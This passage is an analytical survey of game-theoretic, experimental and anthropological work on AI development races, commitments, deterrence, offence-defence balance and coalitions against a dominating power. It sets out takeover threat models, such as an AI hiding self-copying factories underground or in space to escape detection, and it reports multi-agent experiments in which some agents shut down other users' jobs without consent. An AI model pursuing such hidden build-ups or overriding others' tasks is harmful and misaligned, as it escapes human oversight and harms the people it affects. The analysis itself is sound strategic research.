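Punishing every unsafe developer may be unnecessary if developers can say in advance what they intend to do. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let each pair of developers promise, before racing, to play SAFE. The promise holds only if both make it, and only those who break it face punishment, so a developer can refuse and play UNSAFE without penalty. But most of the developers willing to promise also play UNSAFE if their partner refuses, so refusing rarely lets a developer win easily.

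Han and colleagues compare punishment that sets the punisher back by 0.3 and the target by 1 with punishment that sets both back by 1. In both cases, developers who openly refuse dominate when disaster is unlikely, punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers who play SAFE without promising anything dominate at higher risks. At p = 0.6, promises reduce unsafe development for most sizes of these two setbacks. But when punishment sets both sides back by 1, some developers who promise SAFE but play UNSAFE survive. An outside institution that slows promise-breakers by 1 achieves similar results, while one that slows them by 0.5 is less effective in the dilemma zone.

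In this model, developers are free not to promise, which prevents over-regulation. But a developer that wanted to dominate and was confident of avoiding disaster could refuse to promise, race openly and win. To stop it, the others would have to treat refusal itself as a breach, which means going back to punishing everyone who plays UNSAFE.

### When some developers have more connections

All these results assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks instead. The results barely change on a square grid, where each developer races only its four nearest neighbours, but they change a great deal on *scale-free* networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few. In a 100-step race with s = 1.5, safe development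 survives on scale-free networks over a much wider range of disaster probabilities, though still not throughout the dilemma zone.

In this version, a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A hub with many safe partners therefore earns far more than its neighbours, which gives them a reason to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results returned to roughly those of an equal population.

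They also tried forcing some developers to always play SAFE, starting with the best connected. At p = 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest. In million-step races, converting a single developer in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everybody safe. But in long races without any forced developers, scale-free networks sometimes had more unsafe development than equal ones, even at risk levels where joint safety had a higher payoff.

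An egalitarian order could make little use of this effect, which depends on some members earning far more than others. A rich, admired hub could stabilize the order by setting an example, but would also be the member best able to dominate it.

### What people did in a simulated race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people behave in a version of the race model. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The average age was about 28, and 44% of those in the main analysis came from South Africa.

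Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose SAFE, which moved them one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both played SAFE and 2 if both played UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the points.

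The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If the players tied, both faced this risk, but a loser did not.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | UNSAFE choices after round 1 | Expected points each if both always play SAFE | Expected points each if both always play UNSAFE |
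|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they raced. Neither prediction held. The 10% group, which they added later, played UNSAFE significantly more often than either of the other groups.

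The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, the odds that a participant would play UNSAFE were about 2.3 times higher if the rival had just played it. But that analysis was exploratory, and in the planned regression the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest models, when both participants had played SAFE in the previous round, each additional step of lead lowered a participant's odds of playing UNSAFE by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in that model and not significant in the other. When both had played UNSAFE, the estimates show slightly higher odds of playing UNSAFE with a larger lead.

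Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the experiment with a fourth strategy, which starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival. When imitation is strong, the most common strategy is always unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60%, and conditionally safe at 90%. At 90%, the model predicts almost no unsafe play, but participants chose UNSAFE more than half the time. The model fits the data best when imitation is very random (β = 0.01), so that a player has only a 62% chance of copying somebody who earns 50 points more.

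In this model, always playing SAFE is never an equilibrium, because a rival can play UNSAFE once, copy the safe player from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that single breach carries at most a 10% risk of a setback. Conditional safety succeeds when the risk is high partly because a player who stays half a step behind never faces the setback that winners risk, but the loser of a race to superintelligence would not have this protection.

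The participants saw every breach as soon as it happened, yet most of their choices were UNSAFE. They could respond only by playing UNSAFE themselves, so the experiment does not show how they would have behaved if they could have slowed a rival down. They also had only a few pounds at stake.

### Why evolutionary stability promises less than it seems to

The drift that erodes punishment is an example of a general problem. In the early 1980s, Robert Axelrod argued that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat are evolutionarily stable when players meet repeatedly. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that any strategy without randomness can become less common when some mix of rare new strategies enters the population.

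Suppose two kinds of newcomer enter a population that plays tit for tat, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. A *suspicious* player builds in the first round and then copies its partner. A *forgiving* player retaliates only after two breaches in a row. Tit-for-tat and forgiving players all earn 30 among themselves. Against a suspicious player, a tit-for-tat player earns 23.7 because the two take turns retaliating. A forgiving player ignores the first breach and earns 27, so forgiving players spread.

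Once the forgiving players are common, a third kind of newcomer can exploit them by building in every other round. It never breaches twice in a row, so they never retaliate, and it earns 40.5. Against tit for tat it would have earned only 26.3, less than the 30 from holding back. The suspicious players could not have invaded the original population by themselves, but their presence gave forgiving players an advantage, which allowed the players that build every other round to invade.

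Unconditional cooperators can do the same damage with even less help. They earn the same payoff as the natives in a peaceful population, so they can spread by random drift alone.

*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* mentions a series of proofs by other researchers that extended Boyd and Lorberbaum's result over the next 15 years. But ties are less of a problem if players occasionally make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a strategy without randomness can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. An accidental breach reveals which players punish, so punishers and unconditional cooperators no longer get the same payoff. This protects the punishers only if punishing gives them a higher payoff than letting the breach pass. A social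 order might use the same effect deliberately by making sure that its members gain from penalising small violations while the stakes are low.

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak reached a more favourable result in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (1995) and *The evolutionary stability of cooperation* (1997). They used a weaker test than Maynard Smith's definition: an established strategy must be able to hold its share against any small enough invasion, but it need not drive out every newcomer. Very many strategies pass this test, including constant defection. Strategies that begin by cooperating and retaliate when provoked need the smallest share of the population to pass it, so cooperation based on retaliation is the easiest state to reach and the hardest to disrupt.

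Tit for tat can have a large advantage over constant building. In a simple case with the same payoffs and discount factor, it earns more once it makes up 6% of the population. Other newcomers are harder to resist, and drift can still erode this margin over time. The result also requires players to keep meeting, which a permanent takeover would prevent.

### How quickly the others must react

In Han and colleagues' punishment model, developers see an unsafe move at once and act on it in the next round. With real secrecy, they might find out much later. Suppose that an unsafe developer has a head start of k rounds before its rival notices, and that the rival then uses the cheap punishment described above, which reduces their speeds to 0.7 and 0.5. The punisher has 100 − k steps left, and the unsafe developer has 100 − 1.5k. The punisher finishes first if

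(100 − k)/0.7 < (100 − 1.5k)/0.5,

which means that it must notice within 36 rounds. The unsafe developer would have needed about 67 rounds to win undisturbed, so the point of no return comes a little over halfway. If the punisher can stop its rival completely, it can act at any time before the finish. Monitoring can therefore be slower if punishment is stronger, but the punishment has to stop or slow the project itself. Fines that leave the project running would do little to deter a developer that expects to win everything.

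Developers may also have too little time to learn by imitation if one of them suddenly takes the lead. In these models, developers learn from finished races, and a strategy needs many races to spread. Punishers become common because unsafe developers did badly against them in the past. If the first unsafe developer to win gains a decisive strategic advantage, the others may see that its strategy worked but will have no chance to copy it or learn to punish it. They could learn from earlier races over less powerful systems if the final race is similar enough. Otherwise, they would have to work out in advance that they need punishers and commit resources to them before anyone has defected.

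## Many AI powers with no agreement, each relying on its own defence

If punishers tend to disappear in peacetime, an order that didn't need them would be safer. One candidate is an order in which many powers have comparable AI, each uses it to defend itself, and no agreement limits what anyone may build. Nobody has promised to punish a defector, but it gains nothing if the others' defences are good enough.

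### How strong defence would have to be

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who set out the idea in 1978, split it into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. If less, each side can restore its safety with a smaller build-up than the one it is answering, and an arms race dies down. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the weapons both sides already have. If striking first is better, even states that want peace may attack out of fear. Jervis thought that if defence had a large enough advantage and states were similar in size, aggression would be next to impossible, even with no authority above them.

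Jervis also asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is hard with AI, because a system that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's. States can also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, many expected the next war to be as quick as Bismarck's had been, but defence proved far stronger than they thought. An AI power that makes the same mistake may attack even though it would lose.

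Suppose there are ten equal powers, and an attacker needs 1.5 times its victim's resources to conquer it. At first, none can conquer another. But if one power grows to 1.5 times the size of the others, it can take one of them, and if it keeps everything it captures, it is then 2.5 times as large as each of the remaining eight. Unless they combine against it, it can take them one at a time. The advantage of defence therefore has to exceed any lead a power could build up in peacetime.

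Defence also has to be stronger in every kind of conflict, since the attacker chooses where to fight. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* cites an argument by Eli Tyre that war between AIs will tend to be fought with whichever technologies are cheap, quiet and good for the attacker. If defence had an independent 90% chance of being stronger in each of cyber, biological, military and space conflict, it would have only about a 66% chance of being stronger in all four.

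Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who model conflict between AIs, draw on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe which suggests that cyberattackers have the advantage when both sides invest little in looking for flaws, and defenders when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same independent chance of finding each one. The attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

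| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Better AI on both sides therefore leaves the defender worse off until the defender can find nearly all the flaws in its software. The defender also has to repair the flaws it finds before the attacker attacks, and new software brings new flaws.

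**Biological attacks** could harm the people who own and run AIs, though not the AIs themselves. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who expects power to stay spread out, thinks an attacker might prepare a weapon against a rival's staff within weeks or months. The defenders would have AI almost as good as the attacker's, and they could work on vaccines or cures openly while the attacker had to hide. It is unclear which side would have the advantage.

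**Military.** *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. Data centres are easy targets because they are large and fixed in place. A power could spread copies of its AI and its weapons over many sites so that no first strike could remove its ability to retaliate, but this would deter only attackers who cared about retaliation.

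Long distances in space may help the defender. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints a passage by Millidge about invading another galaxy. The invaders must slow down on arrival with no help from anyone there, so they have to carry their braking fuel all the way. To slow down by three times its engine's exhaust speed, a ship must set out with about 20 times the mass it will have on arrival, even before allowing for relativity. A missile that crashes into its target doesn't need to brake, so distance may protect defenders more against conquest than against destruction.

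Distances near Earth are much shorter. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that progress in weapons, moving and supplying spacecraft, and tracking objects now favours the attacker in space, though a defensive doctrine could offset some of this. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people say that defence will win in space. One reader who commented on the transcript of his talk put the chance that it will at about 80%.

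### The attacker's dilemma

People who defend computer networks often complain that an attacker has to succeed only once, while they have to succeed every time. For detection, the reverse can be true. An attack that takes many steps must stay hidden at every one of them, and the defenders need to notice only one. If each step has an independent chance d of being noticed, the chance that they notice something in n steps is

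1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If each step of an attack has a 2% chance of being noticed (d = 2%), a 10-step attack is noticed 18% of the time and a 100-step attack 87% of the time. Small thefts would often succeed, but a bid to control everybody would probably take a great many steps, which would make it more likely to be noticed. In the earlier deterrence example, the others had to stop at least 90% of attempts if winning was worth 1,000. At d = 2%, they could do that only if the attack took at least 114 steps before the point of no return and their response always worked.

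Cryptographers have studied attackers who are deterred by the risk of discovery. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules, though they may try to learn each other's data, or that cheats will do anything. Protocols that guarded against such cheats were too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell's *covert adversary* is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, like a company that fears for its reputation. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties catch an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, the *deterrence factor*.

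In one protocol for two parties, one party encrypts the calculation and could cheat by encrypting a different one. To deter this, it must send two encrypted versions, and the other party picks one at random to open and check. If one version is false, the chance of catching it, ε, is 1/2. Sending ten versions and opening all but one raises ε to 9/10. In its most efficient form, the two-version protocol takes only about twice as much work as one with no protection against active cheating. Random checks of this kind might let AI powers deter one another without inspecting everything.

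However, ε, the minimum chance of catching a party each time it cheats, is the same whether the party steals one number or the whole database. The claim that bigger attacks are easier to notice assumes that they take more steps and more people, and AI could reduce both. A secret project that once needed a thousand engineers, any of whom might talk, may need almost none. The guarantee also covers only parties that take part in the protocol. A defector that expects no one to be able to punish it also has little reason to fear discovery.

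The others may also notice an attack without knowing who launched it. If one of ten powers is attacked and the other nine are equally suspect, each is 11% likely to be guilty. If one of the nine is known to attack three times as often as each of the others, its probability of guilt rises to 27% and theirs falls to 9% each, which makes it easier for them to attack without being blamed.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives the strongest reply to the attacker's dilemma. Someone could order an AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, use them to make itself smarter, and keep developing new weapons until one is good enough. If rivals might find the factories, the AI could put them underground or far from Earth. This would resemble a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which the first to attack probably wins. Nine states with nuclear weapons have so far coexisted,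 but the number of players would keep growing as AI spread. According to the essay, a handful of superintelligences under different governments would probably be survivable for a time, but not indefinitely.

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* adds that the defenders might leave space empty, because the companies, police forces and armies that could control the defensive AIs may have no mandate to settle other planets. An attacker without such limits could then build up resources there unobserved. The defenders would have to find the attacker's structures before they could destroy them, though destroying them might be easy, since a projectile from Earth could take far fewer resources to build than the giant installation it hits.

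A defector whose hidden factory had a millionth of a rival's capacity would need 20 doublings to reach the rival's current level, or 20 months at one doubling a month. But the rival could use the same methods in the open. The defector would therefore win only if it grew faster than the others were able or willing to.

### Copying what the attacker does

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is a reason to think the defending powers could keep up with a defector. Roughly, for any strategy that an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move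 and then follow the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first, so both can use the same methods of fighting, trading and expanding. They differ only in how they use what they gain. If the ten powers could always copy one another like this, each would keep about a tenth of the total influence. They might still waste much of it in an arms race. Carlsmith treats this waste as the easier problem, because all of them would prefer to stop and could gain from a deal.

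Copying a rival fails if a member cannot see what the rival is doing, cannot catch up in time, or is unwilling to do the same. Carlsmith focuses on unwillingness. Some members may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering. Some have fragile humans to protect. A member that pauses to think about what is good may lose to one that doesn't, and a member that wants its successors to share its values has to spend resources ensuring this.

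His hardest case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Even a paperclip maximiser would object to that, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Other agents can't negotiate an end to the waste, because the locust likes it, and they can't persuade the locust to avoid an arms race.

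Strong defence doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. It protects what members already hold, but almost everything in the universe is still unclaimed. On a journey that takes the others 100 million years, a locust travelling 1% faster would arrive about a million years before them. If defence favours whoever is already there, the locust would keep what it reached first. Carlsmith notes that all sides may reach nearly the same maximum speed, in which case burning more resources would gain nothing. He doesn't claim to know whether they will, but concludes that the best futures probably require stopping locusts from competing. An order without any agreement has no way to do this, and Carlsmith finds the powers needed to do it frightening.

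### How a small difference in growth becomes dominance

A member can also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Suppose that ten equal powers grow continuously and that one has a growth rate higher than the others' by g. After t years its share of the total is

e^(gt) / (e^(gt) + 9).

The common growth rate cancels out, so only the difference matters.

| Extra growth per year | Years to reach half of everything | Years to reach 90% | Years to reach 99% |
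|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 220 | 439 | 679 |
| 5 points | 44 | 88 | 136 |
| 20 points | 11 | 22 | 34 |
| 100 points | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

In today's economy, which normally grows a few percent a year, a lasting gap of 20 percentage points between two members' growth rates is hard to imagine. If AI and robots allowed output to double every few months, slightly better management or fewer scruples could produce such a gap. Defence would only delay conquest by the faster-growing member. If conquering a neighbour takes ten times its resources, a member that starts equal and grows 5 percentage points a year faster would have enough after 46 years.

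In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) considers how one country might come to control more than 99% of world output without aggression or breaking any international norm. One of Davidson's arguments concerns *superexponential* growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy grows. The leading country then pulls further ahead even if every country follows the same growth path.

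For example, suppose each country's output follows the curve 1/(T − t), which rises ever more steeply towards a time T, and the second country is six months behind the first. Five years before the leader reaches T, it produces 10% more than the follower. One year before, it produces 50% more, and one month before, it produces seven times as much. The gap widens even though the follower repeats all of the leader's growth six months later. Real growth would hit some physical limit before T, and the follower could then catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to claim something that cannot be shared, such as the resources of space.

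Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. They could also refuse to trade with it. Leaks and spying have usually helped followers, but they may help less once AIs do the research and few humans know anything worth stealing.

### Will one AI pull ahead?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the *polarity problem*. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second, which starts later, tries to complete a defence. A successful attack disables the other side permanently. The leader wins if

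**attack time < lag + defence time,**

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. The time that each AI needs to become powerful drops out, because both need it. The lag gives the attacker an advantage even when attack and defence are equally hard.

The length of the lag can greatly change the leader's chance of winning. In one of their examples, the average lag is 15, the average attack time 30 and the average defence time 3, which can be read as days. With moderate uncertainty about all three, the leader has a 0.3% chance of winning. Doubling the average lag to 30 days would raise that to about 75%. "Comparable" AI may therefore have to mean AI that is only days or weeks apart.

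Defenders do better in the model when there are more of them. An attacker with a 92% chance of beating each of nine rivals would have a 47% chance of beating them all if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a flaw in software that all nine use would expose them together. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the strongest also has a reason to defend, because a stronger rival might destroy it while it prepares its attack. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that if the attacker loses nothing by failing, any chance of success is enough to make it attack.

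They recommend making attackers lose more when an attack fails, giving defenders a head start, and keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' strength. In an order based on defence, that uncertainty may also keep members from noticing that one of them is pulling ahead.

Millidge leans towards expecting many AI powers to last, mainly because he doubts that a small lead would grow. AI companies have had to increase their computing power and staff exponentially to keep progress steady, which suggests that returns to self-improvement diminish. If a new model takes three to six months to train, a developer with a few months' lead completes only one or two rounds of improvement before a rival catches up. Building new chips and power stations also takes months or years. Even a much smarter AI would need time to turn its intelligence into control, and in a close race its rivals would be improving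 too. If it did start to pull ahead, Millidge expects the others to combine against it.

He mentions two ways this could fail. A cyberattack could quietly corrupt a rival's training while the lead lasted, and a power that stopped the others from launching spacecraft could take most of the universe while they remained safe on Earth. He also concedes that a large AI might avoid the internal conflicts that have limited large companies and empires, so that its size would keep helping it grow. His argument about training times is the weakest, because an AI could improve its software, or learn as it works, without training a successor from scratch.

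Other sceptics doubt that better technology wins wars. Most wars have limited aims, and the side with more will to fight and more resources often beats the side with better weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. These cases are some evidence that a leader may decline to use its advantage, but they are weaker evidence about a leader that has unlimited aims and machines to do its fighting.

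Together, the arguments suggest that a quick takeover is less likely when several powers are nearly equal and progress is gradual. They give little reason to expect this parity to last for centuries if growth rates can differ.

### When every user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence about many AIs acting for different people. It compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent, the *coordinator*, that served all the users. The 77 scenarios covered researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge their code, patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips.

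The coordinator did better in all four settings. In the computing task, it reached 64% of the best possible result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could send messages and 7% for a team whose agents could not. In the group orders and bookings, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

As computing teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. If AI powers behaved the same way, they would neglect shared tasks more as their number grew, including tasks that belonged to nobody in particular, such as looking for hidden projects. GPT and Qwen agents also shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so less than once per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference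 usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so in this setting aggression did not always harm the group.

But the experiment tested office coordination, and nobody in it could win lasting control. The agents had no defences to build, and their users' requests left room for compromise. The coordinator had no interests of its own, and we could not assume the same of a single AI in charge of the world. Separate agents did not always do worse than the coordinator, either. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on whatever they heard, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Adding a team leader helped in the computing task. But an instruction that everyone follows, or a leader that everyone accepts, is a kind of agreement, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems which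 arise on their own may have neither.

### What members must still watch for and punish

An order in which each power defends itself has a major advantage over one that relies on its members to punish defectors. Each member benefits from its own defences, so it has a reason to build them even if the others do nothing, and second-order free riders are less of a problem. Members can still free ride on the search for hidden projects, because the search benefits everyone.

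Members would still have to search for hidden projects. Suppose that defences hold until an attacker has three times a member's resources, and that a hidden project starts with a tenth of a member's resources and doubles every two months. If members' resources don't grow, the project can overcome their defences in just under ten months. If they need four months to strengthen their defences or destroy the project, they must detect it within about six months of its start. Defences that held against ten times a member's resources would add only three and a half months, because the project would need less than two more doublings. Members would therefore have to track chips, energy use and space launches, and look for waste heat from undeclared factories. They would also have to test their own defences constantly against the newest methods of attack.

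An attacker must suffer some loss when an attack fails, or it can keep trying until one works. At the least, the victim needs weapons that survive the first strike and a reliable way to find out who launched it. It would also help if the other powers stopped trading with the attacker, though nothing in this order obliges them to.

A member that merely outgrows the others is harder to deal with, because it has attacked nobody and broken no rule. The others can either let it grow until their defences no longer protect them or attack it before then. In Fearon's model, the same choice leads to preventive war.

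## Equals who combine against anyone who tries to dominate

In this egalitarian order, members combine against any member that starts to dominate, and they try to do so while it is still weak. A member that outgrows the others can overwhelm any one of them, but perhaps not all of them together. Nomadic hunter-gatherers on several continents have lived under something like this order, so the evidence comes from real societies as well as from models.

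### How foraging bands hold down would-be rulers

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm searched the records of hundreds of small societies for cases where ordinary members stopped someone from dominating them. He published the main results in 1993 and a longer account, *Hierarchy in the Forest*, in 1999. In his view, people are as inclined to form hierarchies as chimpanzees are, but in a nomadic band those who would likely be subordinates join forces and dominate the strong. He calls this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*.

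Most of the control is mild and comes early. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he saw almost nothing, and the people who help him carry it home complain that it was not worth the walk. A !Kung healer explained that a successful young man comes to think of the others as his servants, and that his pride may one day make him kill somebody. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit and hands out the meat. The men often trade arrows, so who this is depends largely on chance.

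If mockery fails, the band can ignore a domineering man's orders, refuse to speak to him, depose him or move away without him. As a last resort, they can kill him. Boehm found reports of such executions among foragers in Australia, Africa and North America, including the Inuit. The band often gives the job to one of the man's own relatives, so that nobody has a duty to avenge him.

Combining against a dominator does not always work. The first person to speak against a violent man risks being his next victim, and Boehm describes a shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly while the rest of the group treated him with "respect". In one !Kung case, the executioners attacked in broad daylight and bungled it so badly that other people became casualties.

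Critics have disputed both the name and the theory. The anthropologist Robert Kelly denies that people have an innate drive to dominate, though he accepts that they compete. Boehm later wrote that his account had met resistance at first but seemed widely accepted. This dispute about human nature hardly matters for AI powers, since a company or a state may seek dominance for other reasons. The quality of the evidence matters more. Boehm used any useful source he found, not a representative sample, and several hundred studies of foragers contain only a few detailed accounts of a political crisis.

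This equality also held only among the "main political actors", usually the adult men, and left much more room for authority inside the family. Some settled foragers had hierarchies, and strong hierarchies returned not long after people began to farm. Perhaps the coalitions worked only while nobody could accumulate much wealth.

### Why a bystander would step in

Helping the victim of a bully is risky, and the victim gets most of the benefit. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), the evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets showed how this kind of helping could still spread among selfish individuals.

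In the model, members of a group differ in strength and find items of food. Whenever one of them finds something, another may try to take it, and the owner can fight or give way. A third member watches and can join the owner's side. If it does, the strength of the pair is

average strength × 2^α,

where α measures how well allies fight together. At α = 1 the pair is as strong as two average fighters, at α = 2 as strong as four and at α = 3 as strong as eight. The helper never gains anything from the fight itself.

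A bystander gains by stopping a theft because members compete for shares of the group's offspring. A member holding R units of food gets a share equal to R^β divided by the sum of everybody's R^β. If β is above 1 and a rich member takes a unit from a poor one, the rich member's R^β rises by more than the poor member's falls, so the sum grows and everybody else's share shrinks. Suppose β is 2, the bystander has 4 units, the victim 2 and the bully 6. The bystander's share is 16/(16 + 4 + 36), or 29%. If the bully takes one unit from the victim, the bystander's share falls to 16/(16 + 1 + 49), or 24%, even though the bystander still has 4 units.

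Gavrilets simulated 200 groups of ten under every combination of six parameters, each with three values. Helping evolved only when allies fought together very well (α of 3 or more). It spread further in small groups, in groups that began with steep hierarchies, and where members could judge one another's strength accurately. Bullying became much rarer but did not disappear.

AI powers could easily have the same motive, since a member that gets far enough ahead may take everything, which is like a very high β. The condition on α is harder to meet, because a pair must be as strong as eight fighters before helping spreads, and the most favourable standard law of combat makes it only as strong as four. However, the model allows only one bystander to help, and Gavrilets expects the effect to be stronger if several could.

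The model also has no communication, which real coalitions depend on. *Avoiding the bullies* points out that members need to communicate and coordinate to control a bully, but can develop those abilities only if cooperation is already stable. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, give gossip the central role. The individuals in their model are motivated only by a desire to dominate and resentment of being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, they can share their resentment and form coalitions, and at a certain point the whole population suddenly becomes dominant over any single member.

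AI powers can certainly talk to one another. Whether they would believe what they heard about a rival's secret project is less clear.

### What it costs nine to stop one

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers count in battle. Suppose m fighters face n fighters, with effectiveness E₁ and E₂ each, and everybody can aim at everybody on the other side. Each side then loses fighters at a rate set by the other side's numbers and effectiveness:

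dm/dt = −E₂n and dn/dt = −E₁m.

It follows that E₁m² − E₂n² stays constant throughout the battle, so the first side wins if E₁m² is larger than E₂n². This is Lanchester's *square law*. When the fighters can fight only one-on-one, as in a narrow pass, the first side wins if E₁m is larger than E₂n, which is the *linear law*.

If nine equal members fight a single defector, the square law implies that the defector must be more than 81 times as effective as each of them to win. A defector that starts out equal would have to double its effectiveness about 6.3 times to reach that point. Under the linear law, it must be more than 9 times as effective, which takes about 3.2 doublings.

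Waiting greatly increases the losses a coalition would take in punishing a defector, well before punishment becomes impossible. The next table gives the share of its forces the coalition would lose in a fight to the end.

| Defector's doublings so far | Losses under the square law | Losses under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 44% |
| 3 | 5% | 89% |
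| 4 | 10% | the coalition loses |
| 5 | 22% | the coalition loses |
| 6 | 54% | the coalition loses |

Johnson and MacKay argue in *Fight the power* (2015) that low losses of this kind helped human coalitions to evolve. A fighter whose side outnumbers equally skilled opponents three to one has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law, but only about a 1 in 18 chance under the square law. None of the nine needs much courage if they strike early and can all take part.

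How much time they have depends on how fast the defector doubles.

| Defector's doubling time | Window under the square law | Window under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 3.2 years | 19 months |
| 2 months | 12.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 month | 6.3 months | 3.2 months |
| 1 week | 6.3 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the coalition doesn't grow. If it does, the window depends on the difference between the growth rates. A defector that doubles every six months while the others double every year doubles relative to them each year, so the top row applies. The others must both discover the defector and respond within the window. If the response takes three months, as in the earlier example of cutting off a project's chips, and the defector doubles every month, they have 3.3 months to discover it under the square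 law and about five days under the linear law.

The square-law column is probably too generous to the coalition, because an AI power can grow by running more copies as well as by improving each one. Under the square law, strength rises with the square of the number of units but only in proportion to their quality. A defector that adds units instead of improving them therefore needs only nine times as many as each member has to match the coalition, which takes 3.2 doublings under either law.

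The nine also have to fight at the same time. If the defector can fight them one after another, each fight uses up an equal amount of its strength, and being nine times as effective as a single member is again enough, even under the square law. Fighting together therefore helps the coalition as much as making every member nine times as effective.

Johnson and MacKay report that the square law also has little support from real battles, where outcomes more often look linear because the weaker side can usually stop its enemies from all attacking at once. In 1867 about a thousand Sioux warriors attacked a few dozen soldiers and civilians behind a ring of wagons in Wyoming. They came up a narrow ravine where the men in front blocked the men behind, and they failed to take the position. A defector could try something similar by putting its computers underground and cutting most of their links to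 the outside. In a cyberattack, nine members who all use similar AI might find the same few flaws, so the ninth would add almost nothing.

### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing still takes something from each member, even if only a little, so second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others, remain a problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite a 1992 result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishment can spread at first if the punisher itself gains more than it loses by punishing, but only to a modest level. Once there are enough punishers, a newcomer does better by letting them do the punishing.

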